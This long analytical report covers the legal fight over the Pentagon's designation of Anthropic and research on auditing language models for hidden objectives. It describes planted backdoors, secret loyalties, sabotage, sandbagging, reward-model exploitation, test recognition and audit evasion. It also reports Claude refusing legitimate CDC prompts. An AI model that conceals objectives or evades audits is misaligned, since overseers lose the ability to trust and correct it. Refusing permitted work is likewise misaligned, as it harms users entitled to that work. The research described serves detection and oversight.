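With the backdoor claim gone, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Many suppliers of military software could try to slip something unwanted into an update. In Judge Lin's view, Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said it did not trust the company, mainly citing its public criticism and its stubbornness over terms.

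She also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage:

- Three days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude.
- On 4 March, the day after the formal designation and two days after calling the company hostile, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".
- In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

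The Defense Production Act threat is the weakest of these. A government might compel a supplier precisely because it thinks the supplier is unreliable, though it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep delivering software. The interest in Mythos is also ambiguous, since an agency can study a powerful model in isolation without trusting its maker. The email is much harder to reconcile with real suspicion. An official who believed that Anthropic might poison its models would hardly be eager to buy more of them, and this official wrote the risk assessment. He was also negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

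On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage. She struck down the designation along with Hegseth's ban on contractors.

Her evidence of pretext is strong, but it concerns the Pentagon's motives, and an official can make a true charge in bad faith. If Michael did not believe his own memorandum, readers should give it no weight for or against Anthropic. The case that Anthropic had no kill switch rests on the technical evidence, and would be just as strong if everyone at the Pentagon had been sincere.

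Anthropic's refusal is evidence both for and against a secret plan to obstruct the military. A company with such a plan would have done better to sign the contract, keep quiet and avoid scrutiny. If such a company were half as likely as an honest one to refuse publicly, the refusal should halve the odds of a secret plan. But the refusal also shows that Anthropic has strong views about how its model should be used, and a company with strong views is more likely to train them into the model.

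### A different law and a different worry

On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, so the rulings conflict less directly than the headlines suggested.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
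| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Main worry the judges examined | Anthropic might secretly tamper with a model | Claude might not do what the Pentagon needed |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
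| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers. He reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the argument about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

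None of these reasons depends on Anthropic having a bad motive or access to a model after delivery. Katsas looked instead at training. He described how Anthropic prevents Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and trains it on a written constitution of general principles. He quoted Amodei's description of the intended result as "a coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology". An officer who needs a model to carry out an order may worry that one trained this way would refuse.

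Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This worry differs from the kill switch because the model would refuse as a result of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening, perhaps in a situation that its makers never considered. Proof that the model is static doesn't address this worry and even makes it slightly worse, because if Claude refused a proper order in the middle of an operation, Anthropic could not fix it.

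There is modest evidence that such refusals happen. In the main episode in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no indication that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The episode shows that built-in restrictions can obstruct legitimate government work. It gives almost no support to the suspicion of a hidden objective, since Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests and the refusals were visible.

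At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model the Pentagon could buy. They are reasons for caution about the technology, but they justify excluding one supplier only if its models are less dependable than the alternatives.

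Supporters of the Pentagon say that Anthropic does differ from its rivals, because it insisted on limiting lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces "operational uncertainty" whenever a vital supplier reserves control over what the military may do. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, grants that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. The objection is to the supplier's power, so it would apply even to a supplier with the best intentions.

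Critics reply that the majority stretched the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that it took the meaning of key terms from a dictionary, even though Congress's own words point to a different sort of threat. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. This worry has some force. The law lists "otherwise manipulate" after sabotage, the malicious introduction of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. On a broad enough reading, almost any supplier that builds safety limits into a product and tells the customer about them could count as manipulating the product.

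### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not". She would have had much less reason to dissent if she thought the definition covered Anthropic. The summary also conflicts with her remarks in May, when, according to Bloomberg Government, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part. The Clearinghouse page contains at least one other mistake, since it gives two different volume numbers for the published opinion.

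Her remarks in May were close to Judge Lin's view. She and Lin both looked for signs that Anthropic meant harm and found none, whereas the majority relied on the possibility that Claude would not perform as the Pentagon wished.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in November, and the panel's ruling stood. The government has also appealed against Judge Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

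### How good were the grounds?

The Pentagon had poor grounds for believing that Anthropic could shut down or alter a model already in the Pentagon's systems. Officials could have asked their own engineers how deployment worked, and they stopped defending the claim once Anthropic explained the process in court.

Nothing in either case rules out that Anthropic trained a hidden objective into Claude before delivery. A company could have shaped a model's behaviour in training even if it has no access to the model after deployment. But the government presented no sign of such an objective, and any supplier could have done the same. If the Pentagon takes this possibility seriously, it has the same reason to examine the models it bought from Anthropic's competitors.

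According to Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because weighing the risks of new technology was his job. Judges who review a national security decision ask whether the official had enough support to make it, and they can uphold it without sharing the official's suspicion. The court did not find that Anthropic was probably hiding anything, and its ruling does not prove that Claude contains a backdoor. Judge Lin found that the government had failed to justify its accusation, but she did not certify Claude as free of hidden objectives.

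Choosing another supplier also requires less evidence than making an accusation. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials put the chance of Claude refusing a vital order at 1% and the chance of a rival model refusing at 0.2%. It would be sensible to buy the rival, even though they were 99% confident that Claude would obey. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. But Hegseth also called the company a national security risk, a public accusation that the evidence was much too weak to support.

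The Pentagon could have gathered better evidence by giving Claude Gov and several rival models the same lawful military tasks, then repeating them for a different customer, such as an allied army or a civilian rescue service. If Claude had refused a task for every customer, its known restrictions would have been the likely cause. If it had worked well for other customers but made subtle mistakes for the US military, the Pentagon would have had its first real reason to suspect something hidden.

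## Can testing a model reveal an objective its developer hid?

Giving Claude Gov the same tasks for different customers would reveal whether it serves one of them noticeably worse. A developer that hid an objective would presumably make it harder to detect than that. Outsiders don't know which commercial models, if any, have a hidden objective, so they can't use those models to measure how often auditors would miss one. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden objective and challenge other people to find it.

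### The auditing game

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective or behaviour into a model, and a second team of auditors, who aren't told what it is, has a limited time to find it. Some games include models with nothing hidden in them, to test whether the auditors report things that aren't there. The first team knows what it trained into each model, so it can check the auditors' reports.

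The method became popular with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, even when doing so made its answers worse for the user.

A later paper, published on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research into models' inner workings, describes how the team built the model. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but one was disliking advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

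Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

### What gave the objective away

The training data mattered most, because it included documents about the fictional study that spelled out the biases for anyone who searched for them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can replay the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

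The agents' most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can label. The autoencoder may have helped only by giving agents another way to search the training data. Agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fictional study, but failed with one trained on other text. This is a problem for anyone investigating a secretive developer, which might withhold the incriminating documents.

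Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that uses two models to read a target model's internal activity. The first turns the activity into ordinary sentences, the second tries to reconstruct the activity from those sentences alone, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internal activity. So testers can sometimes find a hidden objective by examining the model itself, although the agents with the new tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

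Conversation alone gave mixed results. Marks and colleagues used two techniques to get the model to write in a voice other than the assistant's, and it mentioned the biases in 1.2% of samples with one and 11.4% with the other. The better technique would very probably produce a hint within 30 tries, though an auditor would have to recognise it. But when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an openly available one, both techniques failed almost completely, so a technique that reveals a secret in one model may not reveal the same secret in another.

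### AuditBench

One secret is weak evidence about hidden objectives in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only with certain subjects or users. For example, one group of models subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The researchers made four versions of each behaviour, varying how they taught it and how they trained the model not to admit it.

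The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
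|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw passages for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many set-ups in which the target writes the user's message, written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Many prepared openings that the target's answer must start with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester that stages conversations | 30.9% |
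| A push on the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, though ordinary chatbot users cannot use them. White-box tools, which read or alter the tested model's internal activity, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made the agent slightly worse on models trained harder not to confess.

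Success depended as much on how the target model was trained as on the tool. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but in only about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real developer's hidden objective would resemble, so the lower figure is the more cautious estimate.

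Even that figure may overstate how well a real audit would do. The agent was told that every target had a planted behaviour and had ten chances to name it, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. AuditBench also includes no models without a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the same agent would report one that isn't there. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a better investigator with more time might find more.

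### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Some tools produced clear evidence of a behaviour when the researchers tested them alone but hardly helped the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Often the agent didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. The helper model solved this problem by writing dozens of varied prompts at once, which is probably why the technique went from useless to the best in the table.

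Tools can also waste an investigator's time. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Pushing a model towards honesty sometimes made it admit to faults it did not have.

The evidence can also be hard to interpret. One group of models becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another group cheats on impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles.

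When an agent did follow a clue, its results could improve greatly. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. In the easiest version, the agent with plain chat identified this behaviour in one run out of 16, while the agent with the autoencoder, which highlighted features about governance and regulation, identified it in eight. Human auditors may use such clues better than a small model does, but they also have limited time and favourite theories.

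### Getting a model to give itself away

Several newer methods alter or copy the suspect model instead of questioning it as it is. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. An agent using the add-on succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper. However, AuditBench's current figure for its best tool is 58%, which reduces the lead to one percentage point.

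The add-on also increased the number of biases that the rebuilt version of the Marks model disclosed from two to 16, out of 52. Even with the add-on, the model never disclosed that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An auditor might have ended up with a long list of odd habits without knowing what connected them.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports success rates for the method from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and the details of training. In the settings where the success rate was zero, the add-on reported wrong behaviours more than 95% of the time. The paper's alternative is a separate add-on for each suspect model, which requires that model's own training data.

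Another approach is to train a second model to imitate the one under suspicion. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, had AuditBench models answer everyday questions and trained the ordinary Llama model to imitate the answers. The imitators picked up information about the hidden behaviour more readily than the tendency to conceal it. When questioned directly about hidden goals, the original models disclosed their behaviour in about 22% of answers on average, and the imitators did so in up to 65%. The benefit largely disappeared when the imitator started from a different base model, so using this method on a private commercial model would probably require the developer's help.

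In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) relied on relearning being easier than learning from scratch. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already had the behaviour picked it up much faster than one that didn't. The method distinguished five models built with hidden behaviours from matched models without them, which ten kinds of prompting had failed to do.

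The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted for a game. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the trainable numbers could change, training brought this behaviour to 64% of the level it reached when all of them could change. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model.

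With Kane and colleagues' method, the auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance but doesn't need to know what triggers it. That would suit someone who suspects a model of favouring its owner, because they already know which behaviour to look for. But Kane and colleagues did not test for loyalty to a company, and they have yet to compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Larger models and real behaviour

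Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to them in size. They trained three versions to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two that were not saboteurs. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher had two hours to read the results.

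The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being a saboteur and each of the two innocent models less than 50%. Without the researcher, the automated tester caught only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating examples from the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. The result is encouraging for detecting fairly crude sabotage, but the team had not trained these models to hide what they were doing.

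Larger models may be easier to audit. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen3 family, the add-on's accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Larger models may contain more information about their own behaviour for the add-on to bring out. But they may also be better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that, judging by natural language autoencoders, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

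Developers already use these tools on models they are about to release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer had mentioned. This is evidence of something the model wasn't saying, but Anthropic was studying its own model and chose to publish the finding.

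Tools that find planted behaviours may not be able to explain natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that had arisen naturally in models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the function's inputs. An AI agent then had to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity, all successful in earlier auditing games, did not improve the agent's predictions.

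This objection is stronger for accidental objectives than for deliberate ones, because a secret loyalty is also a planted behaviour. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an objective, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would discover one.

### What each kind of access adds

Anyone can talk to a commercial model, and outsiders can repeat each other's tests without having to trust the company or one another. This may be enough to find behaviours that appear often. To find a rarer one, an auditor must happen on a situation that triggers it. Black-box tests have missed narrow secret loyalties in small models, while inspection of the training data flagged them. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor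 that no feasible amount of black-box testing will find.

An auditor who has a model's weights can read its internal activity, attach an add-on or retrain it, and may find signs of an objective that isn't affecting the current answer. This evidence is harder to interpret, though, and natural language autoencoders sometimes describe things that are not in the conversation. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and try to confirm them by other means. Some weight-based methods, including the one Kane and colleagues tested, could also work through a service that lets customers retrain a model without seeing its weights.

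Training data can show where a behaviour came from, and it is the only one of the three that bears directly on whether somebody intended it. But there is so much of it that auditors can look in the wrong part. When agents in the Marks game could search only the earliest documents, they found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and searched mainly there.

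### When the developer is the suspect

There is an optimistic argument that secret loyalties should be easier to catch than objectives nobody planned. It lists five advantages for the defenders:

- They can plant a similar loyalty themselves and study the traces it leaves.
- The culprit will probably have to give instructions to an AI that helps with training, and the company can monitor those messages.
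- Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same principal, so they can check each other's work.
- After catching a culprit, the company can remove that person and train the model again.
- There are few plausible principals, perhaps 25 important ones, or up to 2,000 counting everyone with inside access.

Company leaders, along with governments, are among the most worrying culprits in this argument. But monitoring the messages and removing the culprit both require someone honest to be in charge of the company. If the leaders are the culprits, they control the messages that could expose them, and they could delete the evidence or make their plans in person. They also won't dismiss themselves, although the risk that exposure might ruin the company is some deterrent.

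Outsiders can still plant a similar loyalty in an openly available model and practise detecting it, as the auditing games show. But they would have to guess what the company did, and the traces may look different from one model to another. AuditBench found large differences even between models built from the same base.

Comparing models from different companies is the test that holds up best. If one chatbot recommends a policy that benefits its owner and three rivals advise against it, anyone can see the discrepancy and ask for reasons. But models disagree for many innocent reasons, so one discrepancy is weak evidence, and a hidden loyalty that rarely affects a model's answers may produce no discrepancy at all. Comparison also becomes less useful if one company gets so far ahead that no rival model can judge its model's work.

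Someone who suspects the developer can begin with a short list of its owner, chief executive, largest investors and home government. They can run matched-name tests on each, using prompts that differ only in the name, without the company's help. But an auditor who knows whom a model might favour still doesn't know when it would do so.

The most revealing access is also the easiest for a dishonest developer to corrupt. The developer could leave incriminating documents out of the data it hands over, or supply the weights of a model without the hidden objective, so the auditor would need separate proof that the tested model is the one in use. Results from an internal tool are likewise only as reliable as the person reporting them. If the developer runs the audit and publishes a summary, a determined sceptic will give it little more weight than a denial.

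### What a clean result and an alarm justify

The value of a clean result depends on what kind of objective the search could have found. Suppose an auditor catches hidden objectives as often as agents succeeded on AuditBench, and raises a false alarm on 5% of models that have none. This false alarm rate is an assumption, since AuditBench did not measure it. If the initial probability of a hidden objective is also 5%, then by Bayes' rule a clean result from the best tool, at its average success rate of 58%, would lower that probability to about 2.3%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, a clean result would lower it only to 4.1%.

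If a competent search finds no hidden objective, that is decent evidence against one that often affects the model's behavior, but poor evidence against one that does so only in narrow circumstances. As Prasanna and colleagues point out, no existing test model reliably evades audits strategically, so nobody has measured how well auditing tools would work against a model that could. A search's result also applies only to the version of the model tested.

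False alarms are a bigger problem than the success rates suggest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify which models were sandbagging, or hiding how capable they were. Two of the five models were sandbagging. After 160 hours, the auditors had wrongly flagged all three of the others and missed one of the two sandbagging models. With permission to retrain the models and another 80 hours, they found the one they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. The game was deliberately hard, because the models that weren't sandbagging had harmless oddities designed to mislead auditors, but commercial models have plenty of oddities too.

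Shenoy and colleagues later tried their add-on on the two sandbagging models. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other secrets. One such report would therefore raise an estimated 5% chance that a model is sandbagging to only about 10%.

A confession is stronger evidence when it is specific. Prasanna and colleagues checked whether copying an innocent model would produce false confessions, and it almost never did for 12 of the 14 behaviours, the exceptions being emotional attachment and self-promotion. When pressed to name a hidden goal, innocent models often make one up about keeping users engaged or promoting their maker. A user who gets a chatbot to admit that it exists to serve its owner has therefore learned very little, because an innocent one might say something similar under pressure. An unprompted, detailed preference for one country's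 foreign policy would be much harder to explain away.

If a test suggests a hidden objective, that is a good reason to try another method that fails in different ways. If black-box comparisons, a retraining test and readings of the model's internals all point to the same principal, the most likely explanation is an objective favouring that principal. Showing that someone put it there on purpose would still take training records or testimony.

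## What can outside auditors of an AI company establish?

Even a good test of a model depends on the developer's cooperation. The developer normally chooses which version the testers get, what else they may look at, how long they have and whether they can publish the results. There are honest reasons to set these limits, since the developer's models and methods are valuable, but a dishonest developer could use them to spoil the test.

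Outside auditors could overcome some limits of model testing by auditing the company as well. They could ask who chose the training data and why, compare the answers with the company's records, and check whether customers get the same model that the testers saw. They might also find evidence of the developer's intentions, which model tests rarely provide.

### A product that recognises a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars designed to pass emissions tests without meeting the same limits on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected official tests from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official laboratories had measured emissions correctly,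 but only under conditions the software could detect. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to some cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Language models can sometimes recognise tests too. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges as one limitation that its models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

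Studying what a chatbot does for real customers is the closest auditors can get to testing it in everyday use. Outsiders can do a little of this with their own accounts, but the developer holds nearly all the conversations. An auditor given access inside the company could examine a sample of them, with protection for users' privacy, and read the emails of the people who designed the tests.

### A plan for auditing AI companies

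*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing the companies with the most capable models. Outside auditors with deep but secure access to private information would check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI by customers or criminals, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. A secret loyalty doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. If a company's leaders ordered it, the behaviour is intended, and no outsider has misused or stolen anything. An auditor could still look for a secret loyalty by checking a company's claim that its models have none, but only if the company makes that claim.

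Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a sound verdict on one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a company might release a harmless model while its own staff rely on another that the public never sees. Auditors would therefore need access to the models' internal workings, the training process, governance records and staff. They would also see how the company allocates its computing power, which could expose an undisclosed training run. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise material that no outsider may read.

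The plan also covers changes a company might make to its model after passing an audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors should state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Automatic monitoring would follow the parts that change quickly, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

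### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ a lot in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. They say that only an audit at the highest level could rule out "materially significant deception", roughly, deception serious enough to affect the audit's conclusions. The lower levels in this table are limited by how much each relies on the company.

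| Level | How the audit works | Feasible in January 2026? | What it could establish about deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system | Yes, the best current practice | It could expose a claim that the auditor's own tests contradict, but not rule out a substituted model or missing records |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers | It could expose a story that conflicts with records or interviews, but not rule out a careful, coordinated deception |
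| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and assesses the full range of systems and procedures | No | It would make deception much harder, but still not rule it out |
| AAL-4 | The auditor takes the least for granted | No | It could rule out deception that matters to the conclusions |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models. Even that would be an improvement for many of them, because most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. Developers that allow more access usually do so under contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

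Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from a larger market for audits. But by their own account, nobody can yet carry out the kind of audit that would answer someone who thinks a company's leaders are lying.

The lower levels are more useful if the company's leaders are honest. Suppose an engineer secretly trained a model to favour a foreign government. The company would want to know, so it would hand over the right model and the genuine records, and an audit at AAL-2 might well find the engineer's work. The same audit would be much less likely to find it if the chief executive had ordered the training and could decide what the auditors saw.

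### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews are a good test of how far an outsider can check what a company says about itself, though METR was not mainly looking for secret loyalties.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other private material. METR welcomed this but conceded that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

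METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasoning. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

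Miscounting a survey answer is a minor error and looks more like carelessness than deceit, but someone who saw only Anthropic's summary could not have discovered it.

### The October review of misalignment

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the section on misalignment, more than 60 pages long, in Anthropic's August 2026 report. The reviewers, writing for METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

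The auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think that it monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

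METR's review supports the claim that Anthropic's models were not yet very dangerous, but gives hardly any support to the claim that nothing was hidden in them. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still have an undisclosed aim, such as favouring its owner's tax policy, which takes very little ability. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore mislead anyone worried about hidden objectives.

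In the same section, Anthropic addresses secret loyalties, or something close to them, by claiming that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. Its published argument for this takes up less than a page, whereas it spends about twelve pages arguing that its models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that nobody knows about and that affects everything they do. The imbalance is understandable if Anthropic thinks accidents are the greater danger, but it is less helpful to a reader who suspects that someone at the company misaligned a model on purpose.

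Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims because the companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. The point applies well to the claim that "the risk is low", which depends on a long chain of judgements. A company could make some narrower claims that are easier to check, such as that no training data or scoring rule rewarded the model for favouring the company, its executives or its investors. If that were false, an auditor with all the records would be able to tell.

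### The November assessment of faster research

METR had much better access for its next project, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may improve its models faster than anyone can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews.

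METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on records and on what staff told it. This access was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but METR used it to answer one question rather than to audit the whole company.

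Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those answers as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait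 weeks for a training run.

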